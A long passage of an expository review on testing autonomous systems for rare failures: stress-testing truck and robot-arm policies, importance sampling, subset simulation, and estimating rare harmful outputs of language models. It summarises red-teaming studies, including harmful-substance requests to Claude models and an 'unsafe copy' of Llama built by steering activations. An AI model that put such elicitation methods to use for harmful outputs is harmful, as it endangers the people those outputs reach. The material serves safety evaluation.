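| F-16 avoiding the ground | Diffusion sampling | 68.7% | 98.1% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures more often but represented very few of the ways the lander could fail.

### A commercial truck

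Most tests of these methods used simple driving programs that crash easily. Researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, tried both on Torc's planning software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026).

In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The disturbances are errors in the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. Their standard deviation grows with distance and, for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, is 2 metres along the road. The team chose these figures as the largest errors that a safety requirement might allow, rather than measuring real sensor errors, reasoning that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

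| Method | Test episodes | Ended in collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | Not given | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Random simulation gave the engineers no collisions to study, but it still helped them assess Torc's planner. A simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of random episodes and the planner crashed in none, which shows that the planner is much better. The 3/n rule also puts the planner's failure probability below about 1 in 670, for this scene and these errors.

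The search methods needed more than 300 episodes. Each also used 1,000 training episodes, and adaptive stress testing had a round of tuning before that. Both still found collisions with fewer total training and test episodes than the 2,000 random episodes.

Both methods choose errors to cause collisions, so neither percentage is a failure probability. The 94.6% mainly measures how well the second learner was tuned. With two of the four learning rates the team tried, only 3% of episodes ended in collision, even though the driving software was the same. A system may therefore be unsafe even if a search finds no failures, because the search may have been poorly tuned.

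Diffusion sampling produced collisions at a lower rate, but its results can be more informative because those collisions involved much likelier errors. The log-probabilities in the table differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to an enormous ratio between the probabilities, though the comparison is rough because the episodes differ in length. Adaptive stress testing was rewarded for finding likelier collisions, but it lost at least 5,000 points for an episode without a collision, so even very improbable collisions scored far higher than safe driving. It had largely settled on one pattern, so its hundreds of collisions may reveal very few distinct failures. Warner and colleagues also describe the diffusion failures as more diverse. The lander results fit that description, but diffusion sampling found only nine collisions in the truck study, too few to establish it.

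### Could the truck have stopped?

The team classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have taken braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. It classed the other five as failures of the planner. Another ten episodes were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

The four collisions labelled "unavoidable" may have been avoidable if the planner had braked earlier, because the braking required rises as the gap closes. If a truck is gaining on another vehicle at 10 metres per second, it needs to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 20 metres, but at just over 7 when the gap is 7 metres. The gap shrinks by that much in 1.3 seconds, so a planner that waits that long can no longer prevent a collision it could easily have avoided. In the study, the required braking passed the limit an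 average of only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the first warning from the time-to-collision measure came 2.24 seconds before. To find out whether the planner could have avoided the four collisions, the team would have to rerun them with braking from the moment the other vehicle began to cut in.

### Grouping the failures

Engineers can learn little from a large set of collisions unless they know what the collisions have in common. Warner and colleagues took 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing and wrote each one as a list of the position errors at each step. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise long lists of numbers by finding a few patterns that combine to reproduce most of the variation. A clustering program run on the results found three groups.

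The largest values in these patterns came just before impact, which indicates when the truck is most sensitive to errors. Errors along the road varied more between collisions than sideways errors. For each group, the team reconstructed a typical sequence of errors and fed it back into the simulator. These sequences caused collisions in every scene tested, including similar scenes that had not been used to find them. An engineer could therefore keep three sequences instead of 300 as regression tests.

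The groups describe errors that lead to collisions but do not explain why the planner responds badly to them. The first three patterns also accounted for only 40% of the variation. Some of the errors in them are products of the search itself. For example, the second learner added rightward errors that served no purpose before the leftward error that was needed to cause the collision. To identify a cause, engineers would need to remove parts of the sequence and check whether the truck still crashes, as in the replays of real accidents.

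In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of searches guided only by outcomes. Two collisions can earn the same reward even if one car detected a vehicle late and the other steered erratically. They propose first examining the policy, including which parts of the image influence it and how uncertain its decisions are, and then building scenes around the suspected weakness.

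### Dangerous scenes for robot arms

The same approach works for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking scenes in which such robots cause harm. Their program left the instruction unchanged and added one object, such as something fragile or sharp, to a simulated tabletop. It adjusted the object's position after each run, for up to ten rounds. The team designed the scenes so that a robot could still complete the task safely.

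The six models showed the targeted unsafe behaviour in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes. The program placed the object where trouble was likely, so these figures don't predict how often a robot would do harm in a kitchen. But even before the program adjusted the scenes to a particular model, unsafe behaviour occurred in 39% to 57% of single trials.

More capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the altered scenes. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. The weaker model may have seemed safer partly because it was less competent, like the software agents that failed at harmful requests because their commands were malformed.

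The team repeated the test on real robot arms, with ten trials for each of three tasks. In more than 80% of trials, the arms picked up a knife unrelated to the task or knocked over cups. The team then trained a monitor on the simulated failures to stop the robot when its internal activity resembled the activity seen in those failures. This cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on unfamiliar ones. It also lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks, by 4 percentage points for familiar ones and 10 for unfamiliar ones.

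In one of the ten groups of scenes, no model completed the task. The team attributes this to the added object distracting the models, but without a successful run, the results for that group can't confirm that the robots could have completed the task safely.

### Finding the same failure again and again

If a search is rewarded for finding failures, it can score well by repeating one it has already found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a test program that produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four of the crashes were distinct. The others differed only in details that should not have affected the car, such as vehicles irrelevant to its decision.

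One remedy is to reward a search more for failures unlike those it has already found. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, sorting simulated scenes by the activity they produced inside a robot's network at the start of an episode. On the strongest of three robot models, their method found more usable scenes than a search that rewarded failure alone. The team then retrained that model on its own successes in the difficult scenes. Its average success rate across ordinary and difficult test scenes rose from 67.2% to 80.9%, but its rate on the ordinary tasks alone fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

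To avoid impossible scenes, the program also ran each scene four times and gave no reward if the robot failed every time. This is sensible for retraining, which needs a success to imitate, but less so for a safety assessment. A robot that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 66% chance of failing all four, so the program would often discard a scene that the robot can handle but usually fails.

### Errors that would not occur, and simulators that are wrong

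Adaptive stress testing is only as realistic as its model of disturbances. The original version treats them as independent from one moment to the next, but a badly calibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction every time. If a sensor is off by exactly σ for 100 steps, the sequence of errors gets about the same total log-probability as ordinary random errors, because σ is their typical size. But the chance that 100 independent errors all point the same way is about 1 in 10³⁰. A sequence with a good log-probability may therefore almost never occur in random simulation, yet be common on a truck with a loose camera.

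This matters because steady errors often cause failures. Delecki and colleagues found that the two main kinds of failure in their lunar lander corresponded to constant offsets in its measured position and angle. Before deciding how seriously to take such a failure, a tester should ask the people who maintain the sensors whether they have seen similar errors.

Searching also makes a simulator's faults more troublesome. If real collisions would occur in one situation in a million, but an error in the simulated brakes causes false ones in one in a thousand, a search would probably keep finding the false ones. Do and colleagues warn that programs rewarded for collisions may exploit such loopholes. The truck study did not compare its simulated collisions with real driving, so we do not yet know how many would occur on a road. Engineers can test a few of the worst cases on a closed track, with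 an inflatable target in place of the other vehicle. This would expose a false failure before anyone redesigned the planner to prevent it, though it would not prove that the simulator is right in other situations.

### Whose fault was the crash?

Li and colleagues argue that most published tests of driverless cars support weaker conclusions than their authors draw. One problem is what they call false rejection, in which a car fails a test that it could not have passed. They collected several earlier analyses of simulated crashes:

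| How the test created traffic | Crashes | Not attributed to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles at random positions and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer, which searches for dangerous traffic | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz, which varies scenes and scores the driving | 31 | 10 |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 |

Some search methods try to prevent this through the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) added a term that favours collisions in which the tested car broke formal rules about safe distance and proper response. In most of the resulting collisions, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. *Dynasto* (2026) gives its final bonus only for collisions that meet formal validity criteria.

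The opposite problem is false acceptance, in which a car passes by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they never collide, even if neither driver looks. With starting distances drawn at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic would pass 81% of the tests.

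### What would count as valid evidence

Li and colleagues count a test as informative if the car would fail by carrying on unchanged, and fair if the car could respond safely within its normal braking and acceleration. Suppose the tested car is 20 metres from a junction, travelling at 5 metres per second and able to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, while another car approaches on the main road at the limit of 50 km/h. By accelerating, the tested car can reach the junction in 2.6 seconds, so it can go first if the other car starts more than about 36 metres from the junction. If the other car starts closer, the tested car has to wait, which it can easily do. If the other car starts more than about 56 metres away, the tested car gets there first without changing speed, so passing the test doesn't measure its judgement. The hardest fair test of going first therefore starts the other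 car just beyond 36 metres from the junction. The tested car also needs room to stop behind any vehicle past the junction.

Testers should count each distinct failure once and check for needless waiting as well as crashes, since a car that never moves avoids crashes but is useless. Anyone who reports a failure rate should also state how the mix of test scenes compares with real traffic.

They also require the driving software to be "rational" and "determinate". Rational means that a car that passes a hard test also passes easier ones of the same kind. Determinate means that if the car completes a manoeuvre safely, it will do so again when started from any point along the way. Without these properties, passing a test in one scene is weak evidence that the car will pass in another.

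Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available driving programs, four with separate modules and four that learn to drive directly from sensor data. Five were not rational, including all four learned ones. None was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from that same speed after it had begun braking at 30. The researchers conclude that current testing cannot support the reliability they consider necessary, around one failure in 100 million hours, unless developers design the software to be testable. The results don't show that every commercial system has these defects, but a company that uses success in hard scenes as evidence about easier ones should first show that its software behaves consistently across them.

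Their rules about other traffic are harder to accept. The tests include only road users who obey the law, on the grounds that a car should not fail because someone else was reckless. But that would leave out cases like the death in Tempe, where the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk and the car still had time to stop. A safety test should include people who break the law whenever the car can still respond safely, and leave the question of blame to a court.

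## Estimating how likely and how severe rare failures are

Warner and colleagues stress-tested a truck's planner by searching for failures. This kind of search shows how a system can fail but not how often it will. Importance sampling can estimate a failure probability from deliberately hard tests by correcting for how much more often each situation came up in testing than it does in use, which the tester has to know.

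### How the correction works

Let x be a situation, P(x) the probability that it comes up in use, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. The failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Suppose the tester draws situations from a different distribution, Q, which favours the hard ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is now an average over tests drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. So the tester runs n tests, records cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculates

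estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ.

On average, this gives the true p for any Q that has some chance of testing every situation in which the agent can fail.

Suppose 0.1% of a delivery robot's crossings are hard, for example because a lit billboard stands behind the signal. The robot fails at 1% of the hard crossings and never at the others, so its true failure probability per crossing is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. A tester runs 20,000 tests and makes half of them hard.

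| | Hard crossings | Ordinary crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Tests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures expected | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, which is 1 in 100,000, as it should be. The number of failures would vary by about 10 (the square root of 100) from one set of tests to the next, so the estimate has a standard error of about 10%.

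In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many plain random trials it takes to match the precision of importance sampling. Estimating a small probability p with standard error ε takes about p/ε² random trials. Here p is 10⁻⁵ and ε is 10⁻⁶, so it takes about ten million. Importance sampling needs one five-hundredth as many, or about 20,000.

Much of this saving depends on information that the 20,000 tests don't provide. The tester needs another source, such as the fleet's records, to estimate that 0.1% of crossings are hard. If the share is actually 0.2%, the true failure probability is twice the estimate.

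The tester also has to believe that ordinary crossings are safe. After 10,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule only limits their failure rate to at most 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the whole estimate. Suppose ordinary crossings actually fail once in 100,000, which doubles the true failure probability. The tester then has a 90% chance of seeing no ordinary failure and reporting half the true figure. In the remaining cases, even one ordinary failure, with its weight of 1.998, raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true figure. The estimates would average out to the true figure over many repetitions, but almost none would be close to it individually.

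That is a reason to keep testing ordinary crossings even though they rarely fail. Kim and colleagues do this by drawing a fixed share of tests with the same frequencies as situations naturally occur. If that share is half, no test's weight can exceed 2.

### Learning which situations are hard

In practice, testers don't have a list of hard situations. Uesato and colleagues proposed learning which situations are hard from weaker versions of the same agent. By the end of training, their simulated humanoid fell so rarely that collecting enough falls for a network to learn from would have taken more episodes than the training itself. The humanoid had fallen often earlier in training, and the team already had records of those episodes.

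They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random variation the agent was adding to its actions. For the humanoid, they used data from the last 200,000 episodes of training. To choose a test, their program draws a starting situation at random, as in use, and uses the network to predict its failure probability f. It keeps the situation with probability √f and otherwise draws again. The program can discard many easy situations because querying the network takes much less computation than running an episode.

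The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate when the outcome depends partly on luck. If the agent fails 100 times as often in one situation as in another, the tester should favour the first by a factor of ten. Only the relative sizes of the network's predictions matter. If every prediction is double the true probability, the error cancels when the program calculates the weights.

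| Median episodes needed | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

Estimating the failure probability was harder than finding a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence, random testing needed 11,000 episodes for the car and 510,000 for the humanoid. The predictor reduced these numbers to 750 and 15,000. For the humanoid, it made estimation 34 times as efficient, compared with about 3,100 times for search. The gain was smaller because estimation requires sampling every way of falling in a known proportion, while a search can stop at the first fall.

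Another, simpler search reran the starting positions that had caused falls during training. It often beat random testing, but for one humanoid it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others. Regression tests built from past failures can miss remaining failures for the same reason.

In random testing, 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid never fell, so they could not be ranked against each other. To find out which versions were the most reliable, the team ran each one for 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 processor-days. Reliability had not improved steadily during training, and the last version was not the best, so an engineer who released the newest version by default would have given up some safety.

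### When the final agent fails in a new way

All of this assumes that the weaker versions fail in much the same way as the final agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is not enough if the final agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones.

Suppose a humanoid falls five times in a million episodes from an old weakness and five times in a million from a new one. Because the predictor has no examples of the new weakness, it leads the program to test the situations that expose it at a hundredth of their natural rate. Fifteen thousand tests would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a fall from the new weakness. The tester would report a precise-looking estimate of about five falls in a million, half the true rate.

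The team suggests running random tests alongside the predicted ones and using the random results if they turn up several failures. Even if the predictor is useless, the tester never does more than twice the work of random testing. But the extra random tests do little to expose a new weakness. In the example, 15,000 extra random episodes would have about a 7% chance of including at least one fall caused by it.

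For the humanoid, the team used a network that gives higher failure probabilities to starting positions unlike any in its records. That should help if the new failures happen in unfamiliar situations. But they may also happen in familiar ones, as when Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault around stopped school buses. A predictor trained mainly on cars that waited correctly would have given those scenes a low failure probability. So a predictor trained on earlier versions of an agent is more trustworthy after the agent has had more training of the same kind than after it has been redesigned.

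Long episodes can also make the estimate unreliable. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar predictor to choose practice scenes for robots, including the terrain under a walking robot at each step. When the tester changes the odds at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 50 steps has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.25, the product can range from about 0.00001 to 70,000, so a handful of episodes may determine the whole estimate.

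### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids the need to guess where the failures are by approaching them in stages. It writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given the last stage),

where each stage F is a set of episodes closer to failure than the one before.

For the delivery robot, closeness could be the smallest gap between the robot and a bus. The tester simulates 20,000 crossings and finds that the closest tenth have gaps of, say, 8 metres or less. The tester then makes small random changes to these 2,000 crossings, rejecting any change that widens the gap beyond 8 metres, until there are 20,000 new ones. The closest tenth of these might have gaps under 4 metres, and the next stage starts from them. If one in ten crossings reaches each stage and the fifth stage is a collision, the estimated probability of a collision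 is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 100,000 simulated crossings, while plain sampling would take ten million. The saving grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in their probability requires only one more stage.

The method needs a score that rises as failure approaches. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid had fallen, so they ruled out methods of this kind. A badly chosen score can also mislead. If the robot enters the road because it misreads a signal, its distance from the bus does not measure how close it came to misreading the signal the times it waited.

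Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-made score with a learned one that measures how closely an example resembles known failures in a neural network's internal representation. They tested it on a program that reads handwritten digits, using images with small random changes. The true error rate was about 0.40%. A conventional version of subset simulation estimated 0.96%, while all five learned scores that the team tested gave estimates of about 0.40%. This is a good result, but an error rate of 0.4% is high enough for random sampling to measure easily. The method also needs labelled examples of failure to learn from, and someone testing a very reliable robot may have none.

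### Rare failures of language models

Language models have become a popular subject for this research, partly because running a model thousands of times is cheaper than doing the same with a robot. A model's failures may be rare because the requests that cause them are unusual, or because the model picks its words partly at random and responds badly to an ordinary request only once in many attempts.

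To study unusual requests, Kim and colleagues took school maths problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The failures clustered heavily around particular values. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The team's program starts with random variants, shifts towards the values that appear in failures, and then weights the results to correct for this shift. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision, but in some settings the reduction was less than fourfold.

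The estimates revealed differences between models that an ordinary test score would not show. Two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The clustering of failures is direct evidence for the assumption behind importance sampling, that a small share of situations causes most failures. But the team left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study, so the results don't cover the rarest failures, which may be more scattered.

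### Extrapolating to many requests

A company can test a language model on a thousand requests and then receive a billion from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whether results from the thousand can predict the model's worst responses to the billion.

For each request they measured p, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Even when a test contains no bad answer, these chances differ from one request to another, and the largest of them carry information about the tail. The team converted each one to a score

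ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Results on extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ lies roughly on a straight line, aψ + b. The worst of n requests sits where that share is about 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative because fewer requests have higher scores. The team fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and read off the score for a larger n.

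Under the formula, −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1 request in 100 gets a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst 1 in 1,000 gets a bad answer 1% of the time. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2, or to two thirds of its earlier value.

| Requests | −log₁₀ p for the worst one | Chance of a bad answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
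| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

The team tried this on several Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Underestimating is the more serious error in a safety forecast, and this method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

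Many requests together can carry a high risk of failure even if the risk from each one is tiny. If each of 100,000 requests independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. After release, users change what they ask, and people who want a harmful answer will adapt to what works. The forecast accounts for a larger number of similar requests, but not for these changes.

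### Rare answers to a single request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answers to the same request vary with its random choices. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with its usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

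To estimate such probabilities from fewer answers, the team made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The copy gives harmful answers far more often. Both models assign a probability to any text, so the team weighted each harmful answer from the copy by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The team also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

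The team built the unsafe copy from examples of unsafe text and needed some harmful answers to tune it. A tester may have no such answers for much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026) tried to remove the need for them.

The method trains the copy to raise a substitute signal that varies even when the event never happens. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the log-probability that the model gives that word, averaged across steps. In each of 300 rounds, the program generates 128 texts and adjusts the copy to raise the signal, while penalizing departures from the original model. It strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

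The reason for the penalty is in the formula for the error. Let r be the share of the copy's texts that contain the event and N the number of texts. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the copy has boosted the different ways in which the event can happen. If r is a half and the boost is even, χ² is zero and 100 texts give a standard error of 10%. Now suppose the event can happen in two equally likely ways, and the copy produces one of them 999 times as often as the other. Then χ² is about 250, and the same precision takes about 50,000 texts. Worse, a tester who stopped at 100 would probably see only the favoured way, find all the weights in agreement, and report about half the true probability.

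The team tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million adjustable values, and on a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. For single words with a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text (a token is a word or part of one), 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth when the team used about 1,100 texts from the trained copy of GPT-2. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million texts. Training the copy takes a lot of computing, but even with that included, the method used about 950 times less computing than plain sampling, and more than 800 times less at every text length the team tried.

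The method saved less computing on harder events. It cut computing by a factor of at most 35 when three words had to appear in a set order, and at most 11 when they could appear in any order. For a fairly common event, with a probability of about 1 in 390, it used about 59 times more computing than plain sampling because of the training.

### How far the test events are from real accidents

Yang and colleagues chose events very unlike accidents, such as a particular word appearing in a story that begins "Once upon a time", because they could calculate the correct probabilities another way. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word, including the ones it doesn't pick, so averaging the target word's probability over ordinary texts gives its true probability even if the word never appears. Nobody can do this calculation for an accident such as an agent deleting a customer's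 database.

| Study | Event | Rarest estimates | Saving over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A simulated humanoid falls | About 1 in 110,000 | 34-fold |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answer to a maths problem | About 1 in 10,000 | Up to 156-fold |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer that a classifier judges harmful | About 1 in 10,000 | 10- to 20-fold |
| Yang and colleagues | A chosen word appears | 1 in a billion | Over 800-fold, including training |

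The savings are not strictly comparable, because the studies had different precision targets. Still, the largest saving was for the least realistic event. The harmful answers are closest to what a company worries about, but a classifier decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, those mistakes alone could produce an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

To apply the Yang method to a real agent, a tester would have to find a substitute signal. The team suggests using something the accident requires, such as a delete command. That could work for a known route to the accident. But if the agent can also destroy the data by overwriting it, a signal based on delete commands will leave overwriting almost untested, and the estimate will usually be too low.

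The method also deals only with randomness in the model's own choices. In principle, a tester could still use it for an agent on a website or a robot in a room, because the surroundings respond to the original and the copy by the same rules, so their probabilities cancel out of the weight. But the tester would need to run the copy in a safe simulation, since it has been trained to cause the accident. The episodes would also be far longer than 50 tokens, which makes uneven weights more likely.

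### When the simulator is wrong

Importance weights correct for how the tests were chosen, but not for errors in the simulator. If the delivery robot fails at 1% of hard crossings in simulation but at 3% on the street, the estimate will settle at 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 3 in 100,000. Running more simulated tests will make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes two established remedies. The first is to use the simulator to choose the tests but run them on the real robot, so that the weighted results come from real behaviour. The second is to run some tests both in simulation and on the real robot, and learn a correction from the differences. This correction is hard to learn for rare failures. In 200 hard crossings run both ways, the robot above would fail about six times on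 the street and twice in simulation, which is too few failures to establish that the true ratio is three.

Their own method predicts each real result with a set of deliberately varied simulators and gives more weight to the real trials that the simulators predict with confidence. They prove that this beats a plain average of the same number of real trials only when the reduction in variance exceeds the squared bias that the weighting introduces. For now, running the hard tests on a closed track seems more straightforward for a delivery robot, because an engineer can build the hard crossings from a signal, a billboard and a dummy vehicle.

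### How bad the failures are

In a failure probability, a scratched wheel and a death each count as one failure. The simplest way to include severity is to assign each outcome a loss and estimate the average loss. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars are then worth running only if they crash less than once in 100 million miles, and showing this by random testing takes at least that many miles. Under a standard bound they give, the number of trials needed to estimate the average loss within a given margin grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so making that loss 100 times as large requires 10,000 times as many trials.

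An average can also obscure a rare but severe failure. A robot that is certain to cause a loss of 10 each day has an average daily loss of 10. A robot that has a 1% chance each day of causing a loss of 900, and otherwise causes none, has an average daily loss of 9, so it looks slightly better.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases. The tester chooses what share of cases to include, such as the worst 5%. For the second robot, one fifth of the cases in that 5% have a loss of 900 and the rest have none, so its conditional value at risk is 180.

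| Share of cases, starting with the worst | Certain loss of 10 | 1% chance of losing 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 5% | 10 | 180 |
| 1% | 10 | 900 |

The second robot is better only if the average covers more than 90% of cases. The measure doesn't specify which share of cases to use, and a figure reported without its share can't be interpreted. People also confuse the measure with value at risk, which is the loss at the edge of the tail, not the average inside it. At 5%, the second robot's value at risk is zero, because that robot causes no loss in 99% of cases.

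### Estimating the worst cases

Importance sampling can estimate the tail of the loss distribution as well as the probability of failure. In the delivery robot's 20,000 tests, each of the 100 failures had a weight of 0.002, so each represents 0.002/20,000, or one in ten million, of the crossings the robot makes in use. Suppose 90 of those failures would cause a loss of 1, and the other ten, in which a bus brakes hard and passengers fall, would cause a loss of 1,000. The ten serious failures represent one crossing in a million. The conditional value at risk for the worst millionth of crossings is then 1,000, while the average loss over all crossings is about 0.001.

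These figures are less certain than the failure probability. The standard error is 10% with one hundred failures but about 32% with ten serious ones, so the true rate of serious failures could easily be half the estimate or nearly double it. A tester who cares about severity should therefore favour situations where a failure would do great harm, such as crossings on bus routes, as well as those where failure is likely.

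The estimate also leaves out any worse outcome that did not occur in the tests. Suppose one crossing in a billion ends in a loss of a million. The 20,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of including such a crossing, even if it always happens at a hard junction. Yet these rare losses would roughly double both the average loss and the conditional value at risk for the worst millionth. A fleet making 100,000 crossings a day would have one about every 27 years on average. Reweighting cannot recover an outcome that is missing from the results, so the tester has to list possible harms and judge how bad each could be.

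The measure also depends on whether a "case" is one crossing, one robot or the whole fleet. In the earlier example, each of 829 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment. If the cars get stuck independently, an average of about five are stuck in the worst 0.1% of moments, but if a single cause stops them all together, all 829 are. A tester who calculated the measure separately for each car would get the same result in both situations.

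## Setting guaranteed limits on behaviour

A failure probability of one in a billion still allows an accident. To claim that an outcome cannot happen, an engineer needs a proof that covers every case, and that proof has to rest on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

### Never, whatever the surroundings do

AI safety researchers call this problem learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian at 65 mph in a residential street. The aim is a policy that does its job well and never causes a catastrophe, whatever happens around it.

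The framework assumes a judge, perhaps a quality analyst, who can examine any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge helps during training but not once the agent is in use, when there is no time to ask. A record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. A human judge might miss a catastrophic action that looks harmless, so a very capable agent would need a judge with AI help. The framework also assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic record.

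In principle, a program could search every possible environment for a catastrophe, train the policy on whatever it finds, and repeat this until it finds nothing. But if a robot's surroundings can do any of ten things at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of events to search. Adaptive stress testing and similar methods try only a tiny fraction of them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that such searches are good at finding bugs but provide no guarantees.

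One critic of the framework objected that a policy that is never catastrophic may not exist. If the environment can do anything and the judge considers only outcomes, some environment produces the catastrophe no matter how the agent acts. A delivery robot parked against a wall can still be part of a fatal accident if a car mounts the pavement. The problem has a solution only if the environment is limited in what it can do, or if the judge considers the agent's decisions as well as the outcome.

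Engineers often use both remedies. They might assume that no car exceeds 50 km/h, and require that the robot never moves into a person rather than that the two never touch, because the robot controls only its own movements.

### States from which harm is unavoidable

Once engineers have stated the limits, reachability analysis can calculate the states from which a system can no longer avoid breaking them. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the set of all such states the losing set. They give the example of a car that has not hit anything yet but is approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time.

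*CrossSafe* (2026) gives a standard definition. Let h(s) be a safety margin that is negative in any state s that counts as a failure. The value of a state is

V(s) = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest margin h that occurs from then on.

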